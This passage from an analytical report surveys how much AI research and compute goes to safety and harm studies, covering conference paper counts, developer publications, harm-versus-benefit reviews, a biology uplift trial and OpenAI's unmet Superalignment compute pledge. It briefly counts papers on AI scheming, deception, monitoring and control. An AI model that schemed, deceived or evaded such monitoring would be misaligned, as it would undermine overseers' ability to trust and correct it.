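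The Almanac's figures also imply a worldwide total of about 56,000 safety articles out of 1.85 million on AI, or 3 percent. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that ETO had changed its data in the meantime, so these figures don't show that the share rose from 2 to 3 percent. The American figures show how much such changes can matter. In the edition for 2018 to 2023, 30 percent of the 45,000 safety articles had an American author, or about 13,500. The edition for 2019 to 2024 has only 11,829, although it replaces an early year with a later one in which Americans should have published more.

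### Three leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, covers a smaller and more selective group of papers. It includes all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading conferences on machine learning, the field behind today's AI. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class is for research on the most advanced models and on AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Ethics and fairness form a separate class, and truthfulness, reliability and explanation form another. Many of the articles that ETO counts as safety research would therefore fall outside this safety class.

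| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

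The missing conference probably makes little difference to the 2026 percentage, since safety's share is similar at all three.

The ratio of other papers to safety papers fell from 299 to 11, but the absolute gap between them grew from 2,683 papers to 9,981. People can cite the ratio to argue that safety is catching up, or the gap to argue that it is falling behind. The ratio is the better guide, because in a growing field the gap widens whenever safety supplies less than half of the additional papers. If safety went from 10 percent of 100 papers to 40 percent of 1,000, the gap would still grow from 80 papers to 200.

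The share has risen so quickly partly because it started close to zero. The three conferences accepted 5,630 more papers in 2025 than in 2023, and 643 of the additional papers, roughly 11 percent, were about safety. If all future growth had the same mix, safety's share would level off at about that percentage.

*Whose Safety?*, which used language models to classify papers from ten conferences, puts safety at 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 and 6.4 percent in 2025, compared with 0.7 and 6.1 percent in the LessWrong analysis. The agreement is reassuring, but the two counts are not fully independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59 percent of the papers in *Whose Safety?*, and both counts used language models that read only titles and abstracts, so they may share some mistakes.

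### Why the counts do not form one trend

Safety's share of papers at the conferences rose more than fivefold, from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Comparing the 2026 figure with ETO's 2 percent for the years up to 2023 would make the increase look only about fourfold. The conference figures don't show how safety's share of AI research as a whole changed after 2024.

The conferences are a small and unusual part of the field. From 2019 to 2024 they accepted 31,566 papers, less than 2 percent of the AI articles ETO counted for those years. ETO's total includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, for example. A hospital's paper on software that reads X-rays would count even if nobody considered submitting it to ICML.

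ETO has the broader definition but the smaller share, mostly because its figures average over several earlier years, while the 8.3 percent is for a single recent year. Over 2019 to 2024 combined, 585 of the conference papers, or 1.9 percent, were about safety. ETO's figure for those years is about 3 percent, so the broader definition does cover a larger share of papers.

The definition of safety research can affect the trend in its share of papers as well as the level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. Such papers made up about 8 percent of the total at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes the share as flat since 2019. The narrow count shows a 25-fold rise at the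 same three conferences.

Both could be right if safety has replaced other subjects within responsible AI. Security and safety is now the largest of the four areas Stanford HAI tracks, with 641 papers at six conferences in 2025, and *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers had overtaken ethics papers. In that case, the mix of risks researchers study has changed more than risk research has grown as a share of the field.

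But the keyword count may also have missed some of the growth, because a list of keywords can easily omit the new words that papers use to describe new problems. Stanford HAI's count of security and safety papers rose 23 percent from 2024 to 2025, while the number of safety papers in the LessWrong analysis doubled. The flat share is therefore a reason to doubt that risk research as a whole grew 25-fold, but it is not good evidence that it did not grow.

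The share of AI papers about safety depends heavily on where one draws the line between safety and ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Papers purely on safety made up 2.8 percent of the total, while all three groups together made up 6.3 percent. The distinction partly reflects how researchers work, since 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field.

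### Which subjects grew and which stayed rare

Four subjects account for 73 percent of the safety papers in the LessWrong analysis: interpretability (657 papers over the eight years), training models to behave as intended (457), resisting inputs designed to fool a model (298) and red-teaming (286). Resistance to such inputs was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Some newer subjects grew from almost nothing, including tests for dangerous capabilities (55 papers), monitoring (53), and scheming and deception by AI (34).

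Other subjects are still nearly absent. Only nine papers were about control, five about deliberately flawed models and three about biological risks. More papers, 45, were about interactions between AI systems, but they made up only 2 percent of the total.

The ranking is similar to the one Delaney and colleagues found at three developers, which they explained partly by commercial motives. That explanation works less well here, because many of these papers come from universities, which do not sell the models. Academics may instead prefer subjects with established methods and plenty of earlier papers to build on. Counts can also be low because researchers post papers online about new subjects such as control without submitting them to a conference, or because some findings about biological risks are too dangerous to publish.

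The increase in safety papers has not necessarily meant more research on how AI affects people. *Whose Safety?* reports that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated measurements, such as a model's score on a benchmark. Only 11 percent mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

### Who writes the new papers

Most of the growth at the three conferences has come from researchers with no visible link to the organisations that specialise in AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the safety-minded developers. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers with such a link rose from 5 to 150, while the number without one rose from 4 to 804. The 2026 figures cover the 954 safety papers whose text could be retrieved, of which 16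 percent had a link.

The 2019 share is very uncertain because changing two papers would lower it from more than half to one third. The search also missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to about 17 percent, and including new organisations that were not on the list could raise it a little more. These errors are probably too small to explain the whole fall, and even after correcting for them, several hundred papers a year now come from outside.

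A simple version of the under-supply argument, in which people research risks only when they capture enough of the value, doesn't easily explain this growth. Hundreds of papers are coming from researchers who earn nothing when an accident is prevented. But academics have different incentives from companies. They build careers on publications and citations, and safety research seems to do well by that measure. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had been cited 28 times, compared with 16 times for the average AI article.

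The popularity of language models must have helped too. ETO found that the yearly number of articles about them grew by 886 percent from 2019 to 2024. Chatbots gave academics a popular new subject, and academics can look for ways to trick one without a company's computers. Some of the new safety papers may therefore come more from interest in chatbots than from concern about risks.

Academic rewards can make up for weak commercial incentives only where the research suits academics. They give researchers little reason to spend years on a study that few journals or conferences want, or to run an experiment that needs a developer's largest model. The shortage the theory predicts could therefore persist in expensive or unfashionable subjects even while the total number of papers rises sharply.

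Papers with no link to a safety organisation may still have been funded through university salaries and government grants, which the search did not track. Among the specialised funders, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most frequent, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. These funders' early support may also have helped make safety a respectable subject for other researchers, which acknowledgements would not show.

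If outsiders would now write papers on interpretability anyway, another grant for interpretability may add little, and the money might do more good in a neglected subject. The LessWrong analysis similarly recommends that funders focus on the quality and variety of safety research rather than the number of papers. However, interpretability may still lack research that is expensive or hard to publish.

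Companies write only a small part of the published safety research. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, the ten companies with the most safety articles contributed to at most 3 percent of all safety articles, while the ten with the most AI articles contributed to at most 1.5 percent of all AI articles. Companies are somewhat more visible in safety research than in AI research generally, but this may be because they keep more of their capability research secret.

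### What three developers publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates how much of the research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's list of publications. A language model then classified each one by its title as safety, capabilities or something else.

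The share of papers about safety seemed to be falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind. The result for Anthropic surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023.

The numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so relabelling one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Anthropic's 86 posts cover five years, or about 17 a year, so relabelling one would change the share by about 6 points. The three companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, even though Finke used 90 percent intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 percent ones. One post can also represent much more work than another.

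In an online discussion of Finke's post, a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Finke agreed to add the blog in a new version. The omission could explain at least some of the decline at Anthropic, if the company moved safety articles from one site to the other.

Another reader pointed out that developers publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, a problem that more data of the same kind would not solve. Suppose a developer publishes 8 of its 10 safety projects and 5 of its 90 capability projects. Safety would make up 62 percent of its publications but 10 percent of its research. If it then published 15 capability projects instead of 5 to attract customers, the published share would fall to 35 percent even though its research had not changed. DeepMind's share has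 a different bias, because the company also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models and is free to publish it. This makes safety look like a smaller part of its work than at the other two.

Finke suspected that successful capability research would become public after about six months, but the reader doubted this. If the reader is right, publication counts cannot show how a developer divides its effort. The trends at the three companies are therefore much weaker evidence than the trend at the conferences, where the same rule applies to everyone who submits.

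### Errors, labels and unpublished research

Even rare mistakes by a classifier can distort a very small share. Suppose the language model in the conference analysis wrongly labeled 0.2 percent of non-safety papers as safety papers. That would account for about five of the nine safety papers in 2019 but only 22 of the 999 in 2026, so the true growth would be much more than 25-fold. If the model had instead missed 18 safety papers in 2019, the true share that year would have been 1 percent and the growth only about eightfold.

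The 25-fold increase is therefore uncertain, since it depends on nine papers. The recent share is more reliable. Even if a quarter of the 2026 safety papers were misclassified, the share would be 6.3 percent, about four times the uncorrected 2023 share.

Relabelling is harder to rule out. Researchers use titles and abstracts to explain why their work matters, and a team that makes chatbots better at following instructions can present this as safety research. Similarly, many safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. One crude check is to exclude papers on training models to behave as intended, the subject closest to ordinary product development. This lowers safety's share over all eight years from 4.2 to 3.4 percent. Relabelled work on training therefore cannot account for most of the safety papers, although other subjects may contain some relabelled work too.

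The count of safety papers can rise when researchers switch to a new technology, just as it can when they relabel their work. Someone who studied how to fool image-recognition software in 2019 may now study how to trick chatbots. A count limited to the safety of highly capable systems may include only the chatbot research, even if the methods are similar. This would help explain why safety papers multiplied while Stanford HAI's wider category stayed at about 8 percent. The new papers would still be useful, because research on image recognition does little to stop a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon.

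None of these counts measures how much a paper reduces any danger. The LessWrong analysis doesn't score papers by their relevance to catastrophic risks, because language models proved bad at judging it and people could disagree about it too. Its share of safety papers therefore includes some on narrow problems that may have little to do with a catastrophe.

Counting conference papers also misses a large part of safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared research on AI ethics with research on AI safety. They took ethics papers from the proceedings of two specialised conferences, but found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety. They instead took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and gathered another 1,397 from research organisations and individual researchers. They left out blog posts, where safety researchers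 often discuss their latest work.

The counts also miss much capability research, because companies don't publish it. According to Stanford HAI, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and developers released 80 of the 95 without the code used to train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size of several of their most expensive models, or how much data they used to train them. Paper counts therefore probably understate capability research more than safety research. Safety's share of published papers could keep rising even if developers were devoting a shrinking share of their own research to it.

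## Do studies of AI's effects examine harms as often as benefits?

Nobody seems to have counted how many studies of AI's effects examine benefits and how many examine harms, either overall or by year. In partial counts, research on AI and the environment is overwhelmingly favorable to AI, while research on jobs, inequality and trust between people tends to be unfavorable.

### The broadest count

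*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies published from 2010 onwards and recorded whether each presented AI's effects as mainly positive, mainly negative or neither. Of the 523 environmental studies, 82 percent were positive and 8 percent negative. The 768 studies of human well-being split almost evenly, with 44 percent positive and 46 percent negative. In total, about 770 studies were positive and 395 negative, and the environmental studies account for the entire difference.

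Much of this optimism comes from what researchers chose to study. Most environmental studies looked at particular uses of AI, such as managing an electricity grid, and 92 percent of those were positive. Engineers who build software to save electricity naturally measure how much it saves. Only 11 percent looked at wider consequences, such as people consuming more once AI makes something cheaper, and barely half of those were positive. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI might strengthen polluting industries such as fossil fuels.

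The studies closest to economics show no such tilt. Of those on income, 55 percent were positive, but 48 percent of those on employment and 57 percent of those on inequality were negative. Economists also don't have to choose in advance whether to study benefits or harms, because a study of how AI affects wages can find either.

The count has other limits. It classifies studies by what they concluded rather than what they looked for, so a study that looked for job losses and found gains would count as positive. Many of these conclusions rest on argument rather than measurement. Only 28 percent of the well-being studies were quantitative, and 86 percent of those on existential risk were conceptual. The main search also required a word such as "impact" or "effect" close to both "AI" and a word such as "health" or "job". A trial of software that reads X-rays may never use such a phrase, so the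 count probably misses many benefit studies in medicine. The published percentages also combine all years, so they cannot show whether the balance between positive and negative conclusions has changed.

### Medicine and education

Medical researchers paid less attention to harms than to benefits long before they began studying AI. Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021), in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*, note that most reviews of medical treatments focus on benefits, and that published trial reports contain little information on harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports from leading journals. Of these reports, 89 percent mentioned adverse events, but 27 percent gave no information about severe ones.

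*Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the plan for a review of randomised trials, notes that it is still unclear which harms from AI researchers should try to detect and report. If software misses a tumor and the doctor then misses it too, the trial may record an ordinary missed diagnosis, without mentioning the software's error.

In education, *PARIS* (2026) describes an AI system that reviewed 93 studies of chatbots in universities. The studies examined learning outcomes most often and academic integrity least often. This suggests that researchers study benefits more than harms, but a study of learning outcomes can also find that students learned less. *Beyond the Benefits* (2025) reviews research on the harms of generative AI in university computing courses. Because the review focused on harms, it cannot show how often studies examine them.

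### What companies and universities publish about AI in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of companies with universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers found the papers by searching an open database for terms such as "language model" and by collecting research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

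A language model classified 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability, based on their titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues separately searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for keywords related to high-risk areas of real-world use. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, so a paper with two authors from OpenAI and two from elsewhere counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, 217 of the 3,578 university papers (6 percent) and 67 of the 1,527 company papers (4 percent) were in the high-risk areas.

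| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
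| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These counts include papers that do not study harms. A paper on software that helps clinicians write notes would count under medicine, for example, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were also classified as safety and reliability research. Across all eight areas the proportion was roughly two in five, so papers on the dangers of AI in these areas were probably closer to 2 percent of the total. However, the search would have missed a medical paper that mentioned patients but not hospitals or clinicians. Strauss and colleagues did not count studies of benefits, so their figures cannot show whether those are more common than studies of harms.

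### Do commercial motives explain the gap?

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down problems that arise once people use their products. Their examples include lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Research on such problems could give plaintiffs evidence and put off customers.

The totals do little to support this explanation. Universities don't sell chatbots, but their share was only 2 percentage points higher than that of companies. In the same data, companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability in general, compared with 12 percent for universities.

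The mix of subjects fits better with the idea that companies study the harms that cost them sales. The share of papers on invented facts and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, was twice as large for companies as for universities. The share on misinformation, which mostly harms other people, was only about a third as large. Without the papers on invented facts and coding errors, the overall shares would be about 5 percent for universities and 3 percent for companies. Some of the company figures rest on fewer than ten papers.

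Lack of data may explain why the universities' share is low too. Developers have records of what people ask their models, how the models respond and which safety incidents occur. Outsiders mostly rely on incidents that reach the press, public tests of models and a few collections of old conversations. To learn whether a flattering chatbot makes people's opinions more extreme, a researcher would want to follow the same users' conversations for months. If developers withhold such records because they fear lawsuits, commercial motives also limit university research.

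Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of usage data and giving accredited auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements. Companies that share data would receive some legal protection. Usage data would not fill every gap, though. The researchers who studied doctors' colonoscopy skills needed records from a hospital rather than from an AI developer.

Strauss and colleagues also blame ideology. They argue that concern about existential risk has led researchers, first at companies and later at some universities, to treat the model itself as the danger and neglect its everyday use. Their counts cannot separate this influence from that of commercial motives or a lack of data. The counts also omit companies' unpublished research on their own usage data, the kind of research at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's economics team.

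### What developers report about new models

Developers report their models' scores on capability tests much more often than on standard tests for harm. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models on nine well-known capability tests and nine tests of safety and responsible AI (on subjects such as bias, misuse and truthfulness). Of the 63 possible results in each group, developers had reported 36 for capability and 5 for safety and responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with reported results on more than two of the nine safety and responsibility tests.

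Developers may do more testing than this suggests. Stanford HAI acknowledges that they run their own safety tests but seldom report them in a form that outsiders can compare. The responsible AI tests it gives dates for are from 2021 to 2024, so developers may also be using newer ones. Commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation, because the independent organisations that rank models also concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics. Fairness is harder to score, since a measure that suits hiring software may not suit software that diagnoses patients.

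In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, along with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored how fully each source reported on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (a result with enough detail to interpret it). Developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison favors outside evaluations because Reuel and colleagues found them by searching for work on these subjects, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out.

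The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers can still measure a model's energy use, so inability to measure it does not explain the drop. One employee of a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

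Developers have a better excuse on other subjects. Reuel and colleagues found that reliable methods were lacking for privacy and for the working conditions of people who label data and remove harmful content. Only 8 percent of release reports included anything about those workers. A lack of commercial pressure did not guarantee fuller reporting either. Release reports from non-profit developers and from companies both averaged 0.56 across the seven subjects, though the non-profits reported more on environmental costs. One interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less because they have less money.

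### What researchers wrote about their own work

Machine-learning researchers used to say little about benefits to society and very little about harm. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined the 100 most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, looking at how each paper justified its project and whether it discussed possible negative effects.

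Only 15 percent of the papers explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 68 percent did not mention such needs. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another briefly mentioned them, and the other 98 did neither. The papers mentioned benefits to society about 16 times as often as harms, but most mentioned neither. Performance was among the values expressed in 96 percent of the papers. These were influential papers on methods, so they do not show how often researchers who study AI's effects on people look for harm.

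NeurIPS tried to change this in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements. About 10 percent of the papers in effect opted out, for example by calling the requirement "not applicable". The average statement was 169 words long. Words related to "positive" appeared in 90 percent of the statements and words related to "negative" in 80 percent.

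The requirement seems to have made researchers much more willing to mention harm, although counting words is a crude method and the two studies covered different papers. It did not necessarily make them investigate harm. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) studied a sample of 300 statements and found that some left out negative effects or denied that there were any.

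Ashurst and colleagues suggest several reasons for the greater attention to benefits. Researchers may prefer to discuss minor risks, or risks that do not threaten their own interests or their employer's. They may also have confused the statement with the ones in grant applications, which usually emphasise benefits. Industry-only author teams opted out slightly less often than academic-only teams, 7 percent against 11 percent, but the industry figure represents only eight papers. In 2021 the conference replaced the required section with a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed negative effects.

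### Are harms rarer, slower or harder to measure?

Researchers might study harms less often than benefits, even if nobody had a motive to avoid studying them, because rare harms take larger trials to detect. Suppose an AI tool raises the share of patients correctly diagnosed from 40 to 50 percent and the share seriously injured from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 390 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit by the usual statistical standard. It would need about 23,500 in each group, or 60 times as many, to have the same chance of detecting the increase in injuries. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that randomised trials cannot detect differences in uncommon or rare harms.

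Some harms also take longer to appear than benefits. A programmer finishes a task faster on the first day with an AI assistant, but may not lose skills until after months of relying on it. A researcher with a two-year grant therefore has good reason to study speed instead of skill loss. Luna Carmeno and colleagues call for longer studies of AI's effects on memory and thinking, because the evidence so far is preliminary.

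It is hard to judge how rare harm is from the number of known cases. Stanford HAI reports that one database recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more attention from journalists. The database relies on published accounts, mostly in English, so it would miss a harm that nobody had noticed.

If studies of harms cost more per useful answer, society should perhaps do fewer of them, and a lower number would not by itself mean a shortage. But a rare harm can be very severe, and an expensive study of it may still be worth the money. In that case, the high cost makes the shortage worse, because a company that captures little of the study's value is even less likely to pay for it.

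The difficulty of studying harms cannot explain every gap. The methods used to test whether AI saves a factory energy could also test whether it helps an oil company extract more oil, but Luna Carmeno and colleagues found no study that did this. Commercial secrecy does not fully explain this gap either, since most environmental studies come from engineers and computer scientists studying tools meant to help the environment. Difficulty, habit and commercial interest probably all contribute, but nobody has measured how much each matters.

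### A trial with 153 novices

One recent experiment shows how much work a single risk study can take. Developers and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Models do well on written biology tests, but these tests can't show whether a beginner could use the advice in a laboratory. To find out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

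Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with certain safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

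The study needed a secure laboratory, paid participants, ethical approval, an independent statistician and biosecurity advisers. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, and they alone spent about 22,600 hours on the study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, was one of the funders. Sharing costs this way is one way to address the free-rider problem.

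Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the group without AI, but this difference fell just short of significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

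A result like this does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people succeeded that the study had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. A much larger trial might have found a modest effect.

The trial still provided evidence about the danger. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the actual rate was about a fifth of that. The pooled estimate also makes it unlikely that AI more than tripled beginners' chances on a typical task. Governments would want both findings when deciding how strictly to control these models. Yet a count of studies that reported harm might leave this one out, even though its purpose was to look for harm. The balance between research on benefits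 and research on harms therefore depends on what researchers set out to investigate as well as what they found.

Reassuring results about AI also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do, because models, the tools built around them and people's skill in using them are all improving. Their trial's last session was in August 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. Somebody would have to fund another trial to find out whether those models help beginners more.

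## How much money and compute goes to risk research?

AI companies rarely disclose how much they spend on risk research. One exception is Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute during one week in July. Charities and governments are more open about their grants, but people who add those grants up get totals from tens of millions of dollars to several billion, mainly because they count different things.

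### Six percent of one week's research compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came out a few days after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together. It covers how much AI research AI systems now do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company tracks compute because it shows where developers are focusing their efforts and is one of the inputs to AI research that outsiders can verify most easily.

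The estimate covers 13 to 20 July 2026. It is a share of research compute, which is only part of the compute a developer uses. A company that used half its compute to serve customers, and 6 percent of the rest for safety, would use 3 percent of its total compute for safety.

Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, the company excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. If work with both effects used another 10 percent of research compute, counting it would raise safety's share from 6 to 16 percent. The strict count is more useful for judging whether the market underfunds safety, because developers have commercial reasons to pay for the mixed work anyway.

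Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so the share does not measure the company's whole effort. Suppose a developer has 50 people training large models and 50 looking for flaws in finished ones. The training group might use 94 percent of the compute and the safety group 6 percent, although half of the staff work on safety. The warning is reasonable, but a company that gave its safety researchers too few chips could say the same thing. Outsiders would need to know how many experiments the safety researchers wanted to run but could not for lack of compute to tell the two cases apart.

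The gap between a safety team's share of compute and its share of research labor should shrink as AI does more of the research, because companies pay for human work as salaries and for AI work as compute. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If AI comes to do most of both safety research and other AI research, a safety team with 6 percent of the compute will have close to 6 percent of the labor.

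A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety experiments use 60 units of compute every week and everything else uses 940, so safety's share is 6 percent. If a big training run ends and other use falls to 340 units, safety's share rises to 15 percent, even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed. Developers train their largest models in long bursts, so an average over a year would be much more representative than a week in July.

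Anthropic's release also contains a figure of 12 percent, which journalists have interpreted in two ways. 凤凰网 takes it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research on any subject. The second reading seems more likely, because EconoTimes adds that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit requires knowing how much they use. The 12 percent figure can't be reliably cited as a safety share unless Anthropic's own wording confirms that meaning.

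### Could other developers report the same figure?

The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit would also check figures like these, but comparing companies requires a common definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, for laws or voluntary commitments that would restrict the compute used to make AI more capable. They would rather count a harmless activity as capability research than let a company disguise capability research as something else. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

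Both choices make sense for a limit on capability research, because the limit fails if a company wrongly classifies a huge training run as safety, but not if it misclassifies a few small experiments. The same rules would measure safety research poorly, however, since much of it consists of small experiments. A developer could double the number of these experiments with almost no change in its safety share.

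Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log the chip hours and purpose of every job on their chips, then publish the totals. They argue that the basic version of this method would not stop companies from cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error could be as large as all the compute it uses for safety. An audit that can reliably detect a secret training run might therefore still be too imprecise to show whether safety's share had risen from 4 to 6 percent.

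Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with a hypothetical developer that devotes 66 percent of its compute to capability research. The figure is not evidence of how developers actually allocate compute.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. In July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a team that would work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment research, were to run the team.

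OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, a much smaller commitment than 20 percent of its future compute. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by then. The team would get 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and 400 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 10 percent to just over 1 percent without OpenAI breaking its promise.

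People who knew the team said it did not get even the compute it was promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised amount. Kahn's sources also said that nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20 percent.

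People who leave after a dispute may remember it unfavorably, and the story doesn't show OpenAI's total spending on safety, because other employees also did safety research. The pledge had no yearly schedule, but OpenAI dissolved the team less than one year into the four, which weakens any argument that it planned to provide the chips later. A company gets good publicity as soon as it makes such a promise, but only later has to give up chips that could have trained a better product. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI allocated its chips, so breaking the promise had few consequences for the company until insiders spoke to the press.

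### Monitoring is a running cost

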